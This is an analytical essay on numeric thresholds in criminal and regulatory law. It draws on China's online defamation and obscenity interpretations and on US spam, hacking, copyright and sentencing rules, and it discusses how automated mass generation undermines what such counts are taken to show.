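# Numeric Harm Thresholds in Law and the Strain of Automated Mass Generation

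## What is a numeric threshold in law, and why do lawmakers write one?

A numeric threshold is a number in a rule at which liability, a heavier penalty or a duty begins. Drug laws, copyright statutes and rules for online platforms all contain such thresholds. In September 2013, for example, China's highest court and highest prosecuting office set thresholds for online defamation in a judicial interpretation, a binding document that states how a statute applies. Under it, someone who invents damaging facts about another person and spreads them online may face a criminal charge once users have viewed the post 5,000 times or reposted it 500 times.

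Article 246 of China's Criminal Law contains no such numbers. It allows up to three years in prison for defamation, but only under circumstances that translators render as "grave" or "serious". Creemers (2013) explains in *China's new rules for online expression* that the view and repost counts specify what that phrase means. China Justice Observer, a legal information site, lists the interpretation as valid.

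### The parts of a threshold rule

The Chinese rule has five parts, and every rule of this kind has some version of them. The first is the counted unit, here a view or a repost. The second is the number, 5,000 views or 500 reposts. The third is the counting window, the period within which units are added together. Under Article 4 of the interpretation, courts total the views and reposts from a person's separate acts of online defamation over one year, leaving out acts the authorities have already dealt with. The fourth is whose acts go into the total. Zhengzhou Evening News (2013), which printed the criteria on the day they took effect, lists anyone who organises or directs others to spread the falsehood among the offenders, so an organiser cannot avoid liability by blaming the people hired. The fifth is the consequence, which here is that the circumstances count as serious and a prison sentence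 becomes possible.

In general form, liability begins when the sum of units, over all the acts that the law joins within the window, reaches the number T:

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≥ T

Each u is the number of units one act produced, and n is the number of acts the law combines. Aggregation means adding separate acts, victims or sums in this way so that a court judges them as one total.

What a law counts, the left-hand side of the formula, often decides the case, although the number gets more attention. Suppose the threshold is 5,000 views and a man posts three different lies about a neighbour over one spring, which draw 2,000, 1,800 and 1,500 views. He has crossed the threshold if the rule adds up his acts over a year, since the posts total 5,300 views, but not if it takes each post alone.

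The wording of a threshold determines whether the number itself counts. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2013), a statement condemning the interpretation, puts the line at "more than 5,000" views. The Chinese wording is "reaches 5,000 or more", so exactly 5,000 views is enough.

The count is also only one part of the offence. Article 246 requires invented facts, so a true story with a million views is not defamation. Defamation with a low count can still be serious on other grounds. China Law & Practice's *Legislation roundup* (2013) translates two grounds besides the count: a grave consequence, such as the suicide of the victim or of a close relative, and a fresh act of defamation within two years of an administrative penalty for an earlier one. China Daily (2015) lists a fourth, "other serious circumstances". Reaching the number is therefore sufficient for seriousness but not necessary, which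 matters a good deal to the argument that numbers restrain officials.

### Four jobs for a number

In the defamation rule, the number helps define the offence. Unless one of the other grounds applies, a poster with 499 reposts and 4,999 views has committed no crime.

Other thresholds raise the penalty for conduct that is a crime at any quantity. Dealing in cocaine is a US federal crime in any amount, but 500 grams brings a minimum sentence of five years for a first offender, and five kilograms brings ten. These thresholds divide cases into tiers, each with its own range of penalties. *Brackets are a bad way to regulate*, an essay on an online forum, explains that a few wide tiers are easy to understand and run, but they group very different cases together. In the essay's example, a man of 230 pounds and a man of 630 pounds both fall in the heaviest fifth of the population. The problem is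 worst in the top tier, which has no upper limit, so federal law puts five kilograms of cocaine in the same tier as five tonnes.

Lawmakers can also use a number to impose duties on someone who has done nothing wrong. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must, once regulators designate it, assess the risks its service creates for society and pay for independent audits. A platform that ignores these duties breaks the law.

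The remaining use of a number in law is to multiply. A US court can order a copyright infringer to pay between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, without proof of actual loss. At the minimum rate, ten works cost $7,500 and eleven cost $8,250. This calculation has no threshold T, so the parties argue instead about what counts as a unit. The statute counts works, not copies, so a defendant who made a thousand copies of one song owes a single award.

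### Numbers against general standards

Lawmakers can also set a threshold without a number. Under the Defamation Act 2013, which applies to England and Wales, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, "serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. The Act gives no figure for serious harm, so a judge decides after publication, based on the words and, since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), their actual impact on readers.

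Legal theorists call the English approach a standard and the Chinese approach a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the classic economic comparison, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. On this account, rules cost more to write but less to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for the courts that judge them later.

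Suppose a numeric rule takes C extra days of work to draft and saves s days each time someone applies it. The rule saves work overall once it has been applied more than C/s times. If settling on "500 reposts" takes a drafting committee 200 extra days, and reading a counter saves two days of argument per case, the savings match the drafting work after 100 cases. This is a strong argument for numbers wherever the conduct is common and the cases resemble each other, and online speech often meets the first condition.

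Besides making proof easier, a rule can give people notice. Kaplow argues that people who can easily find out how a rule applies to what they are about to do are more likely to follow it than to follow a standard whose meaning a court will supply later. Before 2013, Chinese writers lacked such notice. Dui Hua, a human rights organisation that studies Chinese court documents, found verdicts that cited page views years before any interpretation set a figure. In December 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to eleven years for inciting subversion, a different and graver offence than defamation, and listed links, reposts or hits for seven of his articles. Most had fewer than 800 hits, while the political manifesto *Charter 08* had more than 5,000. The judges were plainly counting, but no writer could have known in advance what count would matter, or how much.

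A published number also favours equal treatment, since any court in the country should reach the same result for two posters with 6,000 views each. It ought to limit officials too, because a prosecutor who has to show 500 reposts cannot rely only on a feeling that a post was harmful.

Whether a threshold limits officials depends on the rest of the rule. Human Rights Watch reported that, according to state media, the interpretation was meant to give a more explicit legal basis for charging people, which helps prosecutors at least as much as the public. The organisation also objected that the line was low, since popular topics on the Chinese platform Weibo often drew thousands of reposts, and that vague wording elsewhere in the document left officials free to act against almost anyone. This seems right. A number restrains officials when they cannot bring a charge without meeting it. If the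 rule also allows charges for "other serious circumstances", the number makes some prosecutions easier without ruling any out.

One objection to numeric thresholds is that each number is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the law is meant to address. Defamation law is meant to address damage to reputation, but a statement read by five thousand strangers who have never heard of the victim may do less damage than one read by forty people who include the victim's employer. Kaplow's paper contains a partial reply, that such misfits come from a rule's simplicity and not from fixing its content in advance. A lawmaker could write a more detailed rule, such as one that counts only readers who know the victim. But then somebody has to prove who the readers were, which reduces the saving that justified using a number.

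The effect of a fixed number also changes over time. A repost count that was hard to reach when a platform was small becomes routine as the platform grows. Inflation erodes fixed sums of money. Congress last raised the ordinary range for copyright awards in 1999, and US consumer prices have roughly doubled since, so the $750 minimum has lost about half its value.

### The jump at the line

The remaining objection, and the most familiar, is that a numeric threshold treats 499 and 500 differently when they are almost the same. Adam Kolber, a law professor at Brooklyn Law School, made this objection precise in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). He calls a law smooth when a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch, and bumpy when a gradual change in the input sometimes has no effect and sometimes has a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch.

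Kolber (2016) applies the distinction to punishment in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*. In Arkansas, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence. A dealer 100 feet away faces the same addition as one 900 feet away, while one 1,001 feet away faces none.

Kolber argues that such a jump is wrong because the leading theories of punishment all imply that sentences should rise smoothly. If people deserve punishment in proportion to their culpability, slightly more culpability deserves slightly more punishment. If punishment exists to deter and incapacitate, slightly more dangerous offenders warrant slightly longer sentences. Neither theory can explain a ten-year difference over one foot. Kolber calls this gap, here measured in years of prison, rounding error. He allows an exception for deterrence, since people might never notice small increases in a sentence, in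 which case a visible step could deter better than a gradual rise. He also accepts that cheaper trials, less official discretion and fair notice may justify some jumps. These are much the same reasons for using numeric thresholds at all, so the disagreement is over how much unevenness they can justify.

Bumpiness alone is not a reason for lawmakers to replace a number with "serious harm". Kolber insists that whether a law is smooth or bumpy is a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. A flat $100 fine for "driving at an unsafe speed" is just as bumpy as a flat $100 fine for driving above sixty, because in both cases a driver owes nothing up to some point and the full amount after it. The standard only makes that point harder to locate. Kolber's *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021) compares jurors who must apply vague legal categories to someone told to mark where "tall" begins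 in a line of a hundred women, without learning what the label is for. A small mistake in placing the line can greatly distort the result when the law is bumpy but has little effect when it is smooth.

Kolber recommends keeping the threshold but increasing the penalty gradually beyond it. Under a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit, a driver going one mile per hour too fast pays only $10. The Chinese defamation rule partly does this, because a judge can choose a sentence well short of three years for a case just over the threshold. But sentencing discretion can't remove the jump from no crime to a criminal conviction.

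### What a count takes for granted

All of these arguments, for and against, were developed for a world in which two things were mostly true. Automation puts pressure on both.

The first assumption is that producing many units takes effort. Five hundred reposts used to mean roughly five hundred decisions by people who found a post worth passing on, and five kilograms of cocaine still implies suppliers and capital. A court could infer from the count how far an act reached and how determined the person behind it was. If software can produce the posts or reposts in bulk, a large number no longer supports that inference. Yet Kaplow's cost argument also gets stronger, because more cases mean more savings from a rule that a clerk can apply by reading a counter. The pressure to use numbers therefore grows even as they become less informative.

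The second is that one harm leaves one countable trace. Fennell (2024), in *Lumps and Lapses in Tort Law*, notes that accident law passes over the countless small risks people create every day and responds to large, discrete events. Fennell likens this to converting a greyscale photograph into pure black and white. Counting rules do something similar, since a court must identify an item before it can count anything. The Chinese rule applies its 5,000-view threshold to "the same" defamatory information. If one lie appears in 300 different wordings, each with 100 readers, the victim has suffered 30,000 views, but no single version comes close to 5,000. A court can still reach the total if it can show that one person was behind all 300 versions and that the law combines that person's acts. Otherwise the court cannot compute the sum on the left of the formula, however low lawmakers set T.

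## Which laws count views, reposts, messages or files?

The Chinese defamation rule is one of several criminal rules that count online activity. Other Chinese interpretations count obscene files and pirated works. In the United States, Congress has tied prison terms to the number of emails or copies, and federal judges calculate sentences for possessing child abuse images partly from the number of images. Russia and Vietnam have rules that count followers or visits.

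### Views and reposts

When the interpretation came out, Sun Jungong, a spokesman for China's top court, explained the defamation count by saying that each repost puts the falsehood in front of many more readers, according to Huanqiu's news report that week, *最高法:诽谤信息转500次可判刑系实证研究确定*. He added that the figures came from empirical study and expert argument.

In RTHK's *「兩高」司法解釋關於誹謗罪條款評議*, a commentary on the rule, the media scholar Bai Jing notes that neither the court nor the procuratorate (China's prosecution service) explained how it reached the thresholds of 5,000 views and 500 reposts. The two figures imply that one repost matters as much as ten views, which somebody could check against platform data. A single post with 4,900 views and 450 reposts falls short of both thresholds, and the rule has no provision for adding the two together.

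Bai also points out that the numbers apply only to defamation. A rumour that eating salt protects against radiation defames nobody, so no number of views makes it criminal under this rule. Many people misread the interpretation, including journalists in the state press. An and Cao (2013), in *Judicial move aims at online rumors*, reported in China Daily that the 5,000-view threshold also applied to false information that "harms the national interest".

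The mistake matters because the offence that does cover such rumours has no numeric threshold. Creemers, writing on the media-law blog Inforrm, explains that prosecutors can treat a deliberate falsehood that disrupts public order as "creating disturbances", which carries up to five years in prison. The threshold therefore limits officials only in the offence with the lower maximum sentence.

A high count does not by itself bring in the police either. Under Article 246 the victim has to bring the case, unless the defamation seriously harms public order or the interests of the state. Siu, Zou and Tao (2013), in *Chinese Defamation Law*, list seven situations that meet this condition, none of which contains a number. They include a "mass incident" (the official term for a protest or riot), damage to the image of the state, and a catch-all. The 5,000-view threshold may be the main hurdle in an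 ordinary quarrel between private people, but in the cases that worried critics most, those that officials bring themselves, the hurdle that matters is the vague condition of serious harm to public order or the state.

A poster below the criminal threshold may still be liable. As the law stood in 2013, police could detain someone for slander for up to five days, or up to ten in more serious cases, whatever the count. The victim could also sue. Huanqiu describes a false post about an actress that had drawn 925 reposts by 3 September 2012. The actress sued, and in July 2013 a Beijing court ordered the writer to apologise and pay 60,000 yuan. The post's 925 reposts would have met the criminal threshold in force two months after the ruling.

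One early prosecution also weakens the argument that a published number gives people fair notice. *Blurring Social Order With Public Sentiment* (Li and Hallin, 2024), a study of 554 criminal judgments, describes the conviction of Qin Zhihui, whose defamatory posts had passed 500 reposts. According to the Shanghai news site Shine, police had detained Qin in August 2013, before the interpretation existed. Qin could not have known when writing the posts that reaching 500 reposts would matter.

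### The objection about popular accounts

Much of the criticism in September 2013 concerned people with large audiences. According to Global Voices' *What's a Rumor?*, many opinion leaders had tens of thousands of followers, so any unfounded post they made would automatically reach the legal threshold for harm. VOA reported that Pan Shiyi, a businessman who went on state television to support the rule, had more than 16 million followers, which makes 5,000 views about 0.03 per cent of his audience.

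Small accounts have a version of the same problem. The Beijing lawyer Chen Jiangang told An and Cao that the figures are easy to reach once a celebrity forwards a post. One commentator, whose satire Global Voices translated, begged famous users not to repost anything of his, and joked that anyone wanting an enemy in jail need only hire 500 people to repost what the enemy had written. (Who controls a count is a large question in its own right.)

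Others objected to using the count as a measure of harm. Liu Deliang, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, and the lawyer Pu Zhiqiang, who spoke to VOA, doubted that clicks or reposts prove damage to the victim.

Officials replied mainly by pointing to intent. Sun promised that people who expose corruption would not face defamation charges over incorrect details they had not deliberately made up. Wang (2013), in *Web judicial interpretation targets fabrication*, reports a similar assurance from Du Ximing, a judge at the top court, who said that officials should not suppress criticism. Sun also defended the number as a protection for speakers. He told Zhengzhou Evening News and other papers that the threshold was strict because defamation that does not meet the test of seriousness is not a crime.

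This reply is right about the law, since a celebrity who repeats a false story in good faith commits no offence at any number of views. But an account with millions of followers meets the threshold every time, so the case depends entirely on whether the story was false and what the writer knew. Local police and prosecutors judge both first, and the legal experts in Wang's report acknowledged that some local enforcers had misused the interpretation. It had then been in force for less than three weeks.

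Creemers suspected that the repost threshold was meant to make people cautious. Nobody can predict how far a post will spread, so the threshold can deter people even if officials seldom use it. In the Supreme People's Court's briefing *两高一部”相关部门负责人就依法惩治网络暴力指导意见答记者问* (2023), officials reported that since 2019 prosecutors had approved 213 arrests and charged 415 people for insult or defamation. Those numbers are small for a country that already had 591 million internet users in 2013, although they leave out cases that victims brought themselves. They are compatible with deterrence but could equally reflect restraint by officials, so they can't settle whether Creemers was right.

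### Obscene files, in three tiers

The defamation rule has one threshold, which separates crime from no crime. An older interpretation on obscene electronic material has three. It covers people who make, copy, publish, sell or spread such material for profit, over the internet or by mobile phone. DigiChina's *Interpretation of Some Questions on Concretely Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases* (2004), an English translation printed with the Chinese text, lists six numerical tests, any one of which is enough to make the conduct a crime. Grave consequences are also enough, whatever the numbers.

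Article 363 of the Criminal Law sets the sentences. China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) lists three ranges in that article, and the upper two apply to "serious" and "especially serious" circumstances. The 2004 interpretation sets the threshold for "serious" at five times the basic count and for "especially serious" at 25 times.

| Counted unit | Basic offence: up to 3 years | 5 times: 3 to 10 years | 25 times: 10 years to life |
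|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Audio files | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Images, articles or messages | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Actual clicks | 10,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Registered members | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Illegal income (yuan) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 |

Meeting the threshold in any one row of the table brings the same penalty, so one video counts the same as five audio files, ten images, 500 clicks, ten members or 500 yuan. The interpretation gives no reason for these ratios. As in the US cocaine law, the top tier has no upper limit, so 500 videos and 500,000 videos carry the same sentencing range.

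The drafters added a rule for people who fall just short of several standards at once. A defendant who meets no single standard still commits the offence by reaching half of two or more. The rule is rather crude. A seller with ten videos and 100 images is guilty, because both figures are exactly half the standard. A seller with 19 videos and 99 images has nine more videos and only one fewer image, but is not guilty, because 99 images is one short of half. Adding up the fractions would have avoided this. The first seller's fractions total 1 (0.5 + 0.5) and the second's about 1.45 (0.95 + 0.495), so a rule that set the threshold at a total of 1 would have covered both.

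People who spread obscene material without seeking profit fall under Article 364, which carries a maximum sentence of two years. For them, the thresholds for files, clicks and members double, to 40 videos or 400 images, for example. Fully meeting two of the undoubled thresholds is also enough. (DigiChina's English translation has "with the aim of profit" here, but the Chinese text clearly concerns people without that aim.) Under the interpretation, someone who knowingly puts direct links on a website is liable for the number of files the links lead to, even if they host none of the files themselves.

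In 2010 the court and the procuratorate issued a second interpretation, summarised in China Justice Observer's *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws* (2010). It halved the 2004 counts for material showing children under 14, so ten videos or 100 images are enough. It also set separate standards for people who supply publishing platforms, storage, payment or advertising to those who deal in obscene material. The founders and managers of an online group set up mainly to share obscene material become liable once it has 30 members. China Justice Observer lists both interpretations as valid. Chinese courts now have to apply these counts to material that AI systems generate.

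### Copies and works

China's copyright rules used similar units with higher numbers. The Supreme People's Court's *关于办理侵犯知识产权刑事案件具体应用法律若干问题的解释（二）* (2007) made 500 infringing copies a serious case and 2,500 an especially serious one, again five times as many. Those figures suited books and discs. For online piracy, guidelines issued in January 2011 set the threshold at 500 works, 50,000 clicks or, on sites with a membership system, 1,000 registered members.

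King & Wood Mallesons' *New Guidelines for Criminal Prosecutions of Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) explains why prosecutors would want such counts. Few people in China then paid for online content, so nobody could easily put a price on a music download. Network statistics could show how many songs a site offered and how often people clicked on them, so these counts were used instead of a monetary value. In April 2025 the court and the procuratorate replaced the older interpretations on intellectual property crime with a new one, so the 2007 and 2011 figures are now historical.

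All three sets of Chinese rules count clicks, but with different thresholds. The threshold was 5,000 for a defamatory post, 10,000 for obscene material and 50,000 for pirated works. This ranking makes some sense if a view of a lie about a named person does more harm than a view of a pirated film, but the drafters left no sign that they had compared the thresholds.

US copyright law counts both the number of copies and their retail value. Someone who infringes copyright for profit commits a felony, with up to five years in prison, by making or distributing at least ten copies with a total retail value of more than $2,500 within 180 days. Otherwise a first offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year. Neither a hundred copies of a $20 album, worth $2,000, nor nine copies of a $1,000 program, worth $9,000, would meet both thresholds.

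Until 1997, federal prosecutors had to prove a profit motive in criminal copyright cases. David LaMacchia, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had run an online bulletin board where people exchanged commercial software for free. In 1994 a federal judge dismissed the case against him because copyright law did not make his conduct a crime and prosecutors could not use the wire fraud statute instead. Congress responded with the No Electronic Theft Act, which lets prosecutors bring a case without proving a profit motive if the copies made or distributed within 180 days have a total retail value of more than $1,000. The maximum prison sentence is three years for at least ten copies worth at least $2,500 in total.

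### Messages

Of these rules, the US law on bulk email comes closest to being written with machines in mind. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report *The Criminal Spam Act of 2003* (2003) describes spammers who send millions of messages quickly and at very low cost. The provisions of the bill it covers went into the CAN-SPAM Act that year. Congress found that unsolicited commercial email had grown from about 7 per cent of email traffic in 2001 to more than half.

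To commit this offence, a sender must use one of five deceptive techniques, such as sending mail through a hacked computer, forging the information about where a message came from, or registering accounts under a false identity. A shop that uses none of them can email ten million customers without committing the offence. The statute also requires "multiple" messages, which means more than 100 in 24 hours, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year. The ordinary maximum sentence is one year in prison.

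The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* triples that maximum to three years if the volume exceeded 2,500 messages in any 24 hours, 25,000 in any 30 days or 250,000 in any year. Each figure is 25 times the corresponding threshold for "multiple" messages.

The three counting windows catch different senders, and any one of them alone would miss some. The daily limit is 2,500 messages, while the monthly limit averages about 833 a day and the yearly limit about 685. Someone who sends 3,000 messages in one afternoon and then stops exceeds only the daily limit. Someone who sends 700 every day stays within the daily and monthly limits but exceeds the yearly one, with 255,500 messages.

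The three-year maximum also applies to a sender who used 20 or more falsely registered accounts or ten or more falsely registered domain names. The Senate committee had in mind "account churning", in which a spammer registers many accounts, usually by program, and moves from one to the next to hide the scale of the mailing. Because the committee already knew of this tactic, it amended the bill to make clear that prosecutors could add together the messages from any combination of such accounts, and the law included this rule from the start.

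The number of messages can raise the maximum sentence to three years but no higher. A sender of the kind the committee described, with millions of messages, could pass the yearly threshold in one run. The five-year maximum applies only to people who send the mail to further another felony or who have earlier convictions for similar conduct.

The committee also concluded that the bill raised no First Amendment problem. It reasoned that the bill targeted techniques for stealing computer services, not speech, and that the only speech it affected was commercial messages that misled people about where they came from. The Chinese defamation rule also requires a falsehood, so it is more similar to the bill than it first appears. The main difference is that an email sender decides how many messages to send, whereas readers decide how often a post is viewed or shared.

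### Images

US federal sentencing for possessing or trading child abuse images uses a count differently, to adjust a sentence within a scale. Judges calculate a number of levels for each offence and read a recommended range of months from a table. The guideline for these offences adds levels for the number of images, in steps that Congress wrote in 2003: two levels for 10 to 149 images, three for 150 to 299, four for 300 to 599, and five for 600 or more. The ranges have been advisory since 2005.

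For a first-time offender at level 28, the recommended range is 78 to 97 months. Five more levels make it 135 to 168 months.

Under the Sentencing Commission's commentary on the guideline, each video counts as 75 images, so one video adds two levels, two add three, four add four, and eight bring the maximum increase. The Chinese obscenity rule counts a video as ten images. The two rules have different purposes, but a gap that wide suggests that neither figure measures anything very exactly.

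### Followers and visits

Some governments impose duties based on audience size, even on people who have posted nothing unlawful. A 2014 Russian law required bloggers with more than 3,000 daily visitors to register with Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, and take on duties like those of a news outlet, including checking facts. Parliament dropped the scheme in 2017. A 2024 law revived the idea but counts subscribers instead, and owners of social media pages with more than 10,000 must now give the regulator their details. Pages whose owners do not comply may not carry advertising.

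A Vietnamese decree in force since December 2024 requires foreign services with 100,000 or more visits a month from Vietnam to verify their users' accounts and take down unlawful content on request.

A follower count has the same weakness as a view count because it measures popularity, not conduct. But the Russian rule is at least explicit in imposing a burden on everyone with a large audience, while the Chinese defamation rule does something similar through a count that is supposed to measure harm.

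### What the units stand for

| Rule | Line | Effect | What the unit stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, online defamation (2013) | 5,000 views or 500 reposts of one item | Crime; up to 3 years | Reach |
| China, obscene material for profit (2004) | 20 videos, 200 images, 10,000 clicks, 200 members or 10,000 yuan, among others | Crime; up to life at 25 times | Stock, reach or profit |
| China, online copyright (2011, since replaced) | 500 works, 50,000 clicks or 1,000 members | Crime | Stock or reach, in place of a sum of money |
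| US, deceptive bulk email | 2,500 messages in 24 hours, 25,000 in 30 days or 250,000 in a year | Maximum rises from 1 year to 3 | Effort, and the burden on networks |
| US, copyright for profit | 10 copies and more than $2,500 in 180 days | Maximum rises from 1 year to 5 | Stock and the owner's loss |
| US, child abuse images | 10, 150, 300 and 600 images | 2 to 5 more levels | Stock |
| Russia, social media pages (2024) | More than 10,000 subscribers | Duty to register | Possible reach |

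Whether a law joins its units with "or" or "and" matters as much as which units it counts. Under the Chinese obscenity rule, which uses "or", prosecutors need only show that the defendant reached one threshold. Under the US copyright felony, which uses "and", they must show that the defendant reached every threshold. Adding a unit can therefore only widen an offence that uses "or" and only narrow one that uses "and".

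For the same reason, the two kinds of list give very different results when software makes files in bulk. Suppose a person generates 10,000 obscene images in a night, intending to sell them, but has no clicks, members or income yet. The images alone are 50 times the Chinese threshold of 200 and twice what the top tier requires, so the sentencing range is ten years to life. Under the US copyright rule, 10,000 copies of something with no retail value are a thousand times the threshold for copies but fall short of the threshold for value, so there is no felony.

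## Which laws count victims, machines or money?

Laws on hacking, fraud and data theft usually count money lost, people who lost it, or computers that stopped working, which are closer to harm than views or files. Some recent AI statutes likewise define catastrophe by deaths and dollar losses. Lawmakers still have to decide what to include in the total, even though these units seem more reliable than view counts. When many people each lose a little, that decision often matters more than the threshold itself.

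### Ten computers or $5,000

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US law against hacking, punishes people who damage a "protected computer" without authorisation. The term covers almost any machine that connects to the internet. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years for reckless damage, and ten for deliberate damage, if within a year the offence causes at least $5,000 of loss to one or more people or damages ten or more protected computers. Some harms, such as physical injury or interference with medical treatment, raise the maximum in the same way without any numeric threshold.

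CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal statutes, still showed the $5,000 figure in November 2026. Congress adopted that amount in 1996, and inflation has since roughly halved its real value.

The statutory definition of "loss", quoted in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Computer Crimes* (2025), covers the reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, plus revenue lost and costs incurred because service stopped. It excludes the market value of copied data, although a separate part of the Act makes it a felony to obtain information worth more than $5,000 without authorisation.

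Repair costs count toward the $5,000 threshold, and the victim largely decides how much to spend on repairs. Suppose two intruders each alter one file. One victim restores it from a backup in an hour, while the other pays investigators $6,400 for 16 hours of work at $400 an hour. Only the second intruder has crossed the threshold, though both did the same thing. The main limit is that the costs must be "reasonable".

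The dollar test also works badly for botnets, networks of hijacked computers whose owners may never notice anything wrong. If a program slows down 300 home computers and ten of the owners each pay $40 for a repair, prosecutors can prove only $400 of loss. Under the ten-computer test, which Congress added in 2008, the same case is a felony without proof of financial loss. Private plaintiffs suing under the Act cannot rely on that test, and only prosecutors may count losses from related attacks on other computers.

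### Chinese counts of machines, logins and records

China's threshold for sabotage is also ten computers, under the court and procuratorate's *Interpretation Concerning Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases of Endangering Computer Information* (2011). But the main software or hardware on those computers must have stopped working normally, while under the US Act any impairment of data or a system counts as damage. China has similar numeric thresholds for stolen logins, personal information and fraud. Meeting any one of the thresholds in a row of this table is enough.

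| Conduct | Basic offence | Graver tier |
|---|---|---|
| Taking logins or controlling computers (2011) | 10 sets of financial logins, 500 sets of other logins, 20 computers, 5,000 yuan gained or 10,000 yuan lost | 5 times |
| Sabotaging computers (2011) | 10 computers disabled, data altered on 20, 5,000 yuan gained or 10,000 yuan lost | 5 times |
| Obtaining or selling personal information (2017) | 50, 500 or 5,000 records, by sensitivity, or 5,000 yuan gained | 10 times |
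| Telecom or online fraud where nobody can prove the sum (2016) | 5,000 messages, 500 calls or 5,000 page views | 10 times |

The 2011 interpretation also has a test for sabotage that combines a count with a duration. It applies when an attacker disrupts 100 systems that provide basic services such as domain names or billing, or a system with 10,000 users, for a total of one hour. This covers an attack on a single server with 10,000 users, which a test based only on the number of machines would not.

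The 2017 rule on personal information is the most carefully designed of the four. A commentary by the Chinese firm Han Kun Law Offices (2017) describes its three classes of data. The threshold is 50 records for a person's movements, the content of their communications, their credit or their property; 500 for health, hotel stays, call logs and transactions; and 5,000 for everything else. All three thresholds halve for people who sell data they obtained through their work, so a hospital clerk who sells 250 health records from work has committed the offence.

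Unlike the obscenity rule of 2004, under which a seller had to reach half of two separate standards, the 2017 rule has courts add up the fractions. If a, b and c are the numbers of records in the three classes, the offence begins when

a/50 + b/500 + c/5,000 ≥ 1

In Han Kun's example, a person has 20 records from the first class and 350 from the second. Neither number reaches its threshold, but the first is 0.4 of its threshold and the second is 0.7. These add up to 1.1, so the person is guilty. Under the same rule, a record that someone buys and then sells counts once, while a record sold to two different buyers counts twice.

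A fraud conviction in China normally depends on the sum taken, and the threshold for telecom and online fraud is 3,000 yuan. Investigators often can't establish a total, because victims who are spread across the country and lost small amounts may never come forward. Under a 2016 opinion, courts can then convict for attempted fraud based on the number of messages or calls. An unanswered message counts as much as one that cost a pensioner her savings, so the count measures the offender's effort rather than the harm done. US law deals with the same problem by counting the money the offender was trying to take.

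### Loss, actual and intended

Section 2B1.1 of the US federal sentencing guidelines covers theft, fraud and property damage, and uses the same scale of levels as the guideline for child abuse images. Judges start at level 7 for a crime that carries 20 years or more, such as wire fraud, and add levels according to the loss. In April 2026 the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) announced its first inflation update to the dollar figures in more than ten years. The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) set 1 November 2026 as the date for the new figures, unless Congress vetoes them, which it has very seldom done.

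| Levels added | Old table: loss above | New table: loss above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6,500 | $9,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| 6 | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| 8 | $95,000 | $150,000 |
| 10 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| 12 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| 14 | $550,000 | $750,000 |
| 16 | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| 18 | $3.5 million | $5 million |
| 20 | $9.5 million | $15 million |
| 22 | $25 million | $35 million |
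| 24 | $65 million | $90 million |
| 26 | $150 million | $200 million |
| 28 | $250 million | $350 million |
| 30 | $550 million | $750 million |

The Commission multiplied each old figure by 1.36, the rise in consumer prices between 2014 and 2025, and then rounded. Without the rounding, the $95,000 line would have moved to about $129,000. It went to $150,000, so a fraud of $145,000 now adds six levels instead of eight only because of the rounding. The Commission's *2025 2026 Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessment* estimates that 1,680 of the people sentenced in fiscal year 2024 would have received lower sentences under the new figures. Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reports that the Commission did not adopt a further proposal to cut the table from 16 tiers to eight. Eight tiers would have meant fewer disputes over which one applies but a bigger jump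 at each line, which is the trade-off Kolber describes.

Recommended sentences rise much more slowly than losses. On average, each step up the new table requires a loss about 2.25 times as large and adds two levels, which lengthen the recommended sentence by about a quarter. Since ln 1.25 / ln 2.25 is about 0.28, the sentence grows roughly as the fourth root of the loss, so a loss sixteen times as large about doubles it.

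"Loss" means the greater of actual loss and intended loss. Actual loss is the resulting monetary harm that the offender knew, or should have known, was possible. Intended loss is the monetary harm that the offender "purposely sought to inflict", even if that harm was impossible, for example because the target was an undercover agent. Neither includes distress or damage to reputation.

The rule on intended loss used to appear only in the Commission's commentary. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, refused to follow it, holding that "loss" plainly meant actual loss. In November 2024 the Commission's *Amendment 827* moved the rule into the guideline itself so that courts everywhere would calculate loss the same way.

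Intended loss can decide the sentence in an automated fraud. Suppose someone emails a fake $10 invoice to 50,000 people and 300 pay. The actual loss is $3,000, which adds nothing to the offence level. If the sender aimed to collect from everyone, the intended loss is $500,000, which adds 12 levels. The defence would argue that nobody who sends 50,000 fake invoices expects 50,000 payments. The phrase "purposely sought" allows that argument, and the outcome can greatly affect the prison term.

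### Who is a victim?

The guideline also adds levels for victims. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Economic Crime Victims* (2026) gives the current tiers:

- two levels for ten or more victims, for mass marketing, or for substantial financial hardship to at least one victim
- four levels for substantial financial hardship to five or more
- six levels for substantial financial hardship to 25 or more

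Signs of hardship include bankruptcy, the loss of retirement savings, or a forced move to a cheaper home. Only the largest applicable addition counts.

Until the U.S. Sentencing Commission changed the guideline in 2015, its tiers depended only on the number of victims, not on how much each one lost. In the 2010 version, ten victims added two levels, 50 added four and 250 added six.

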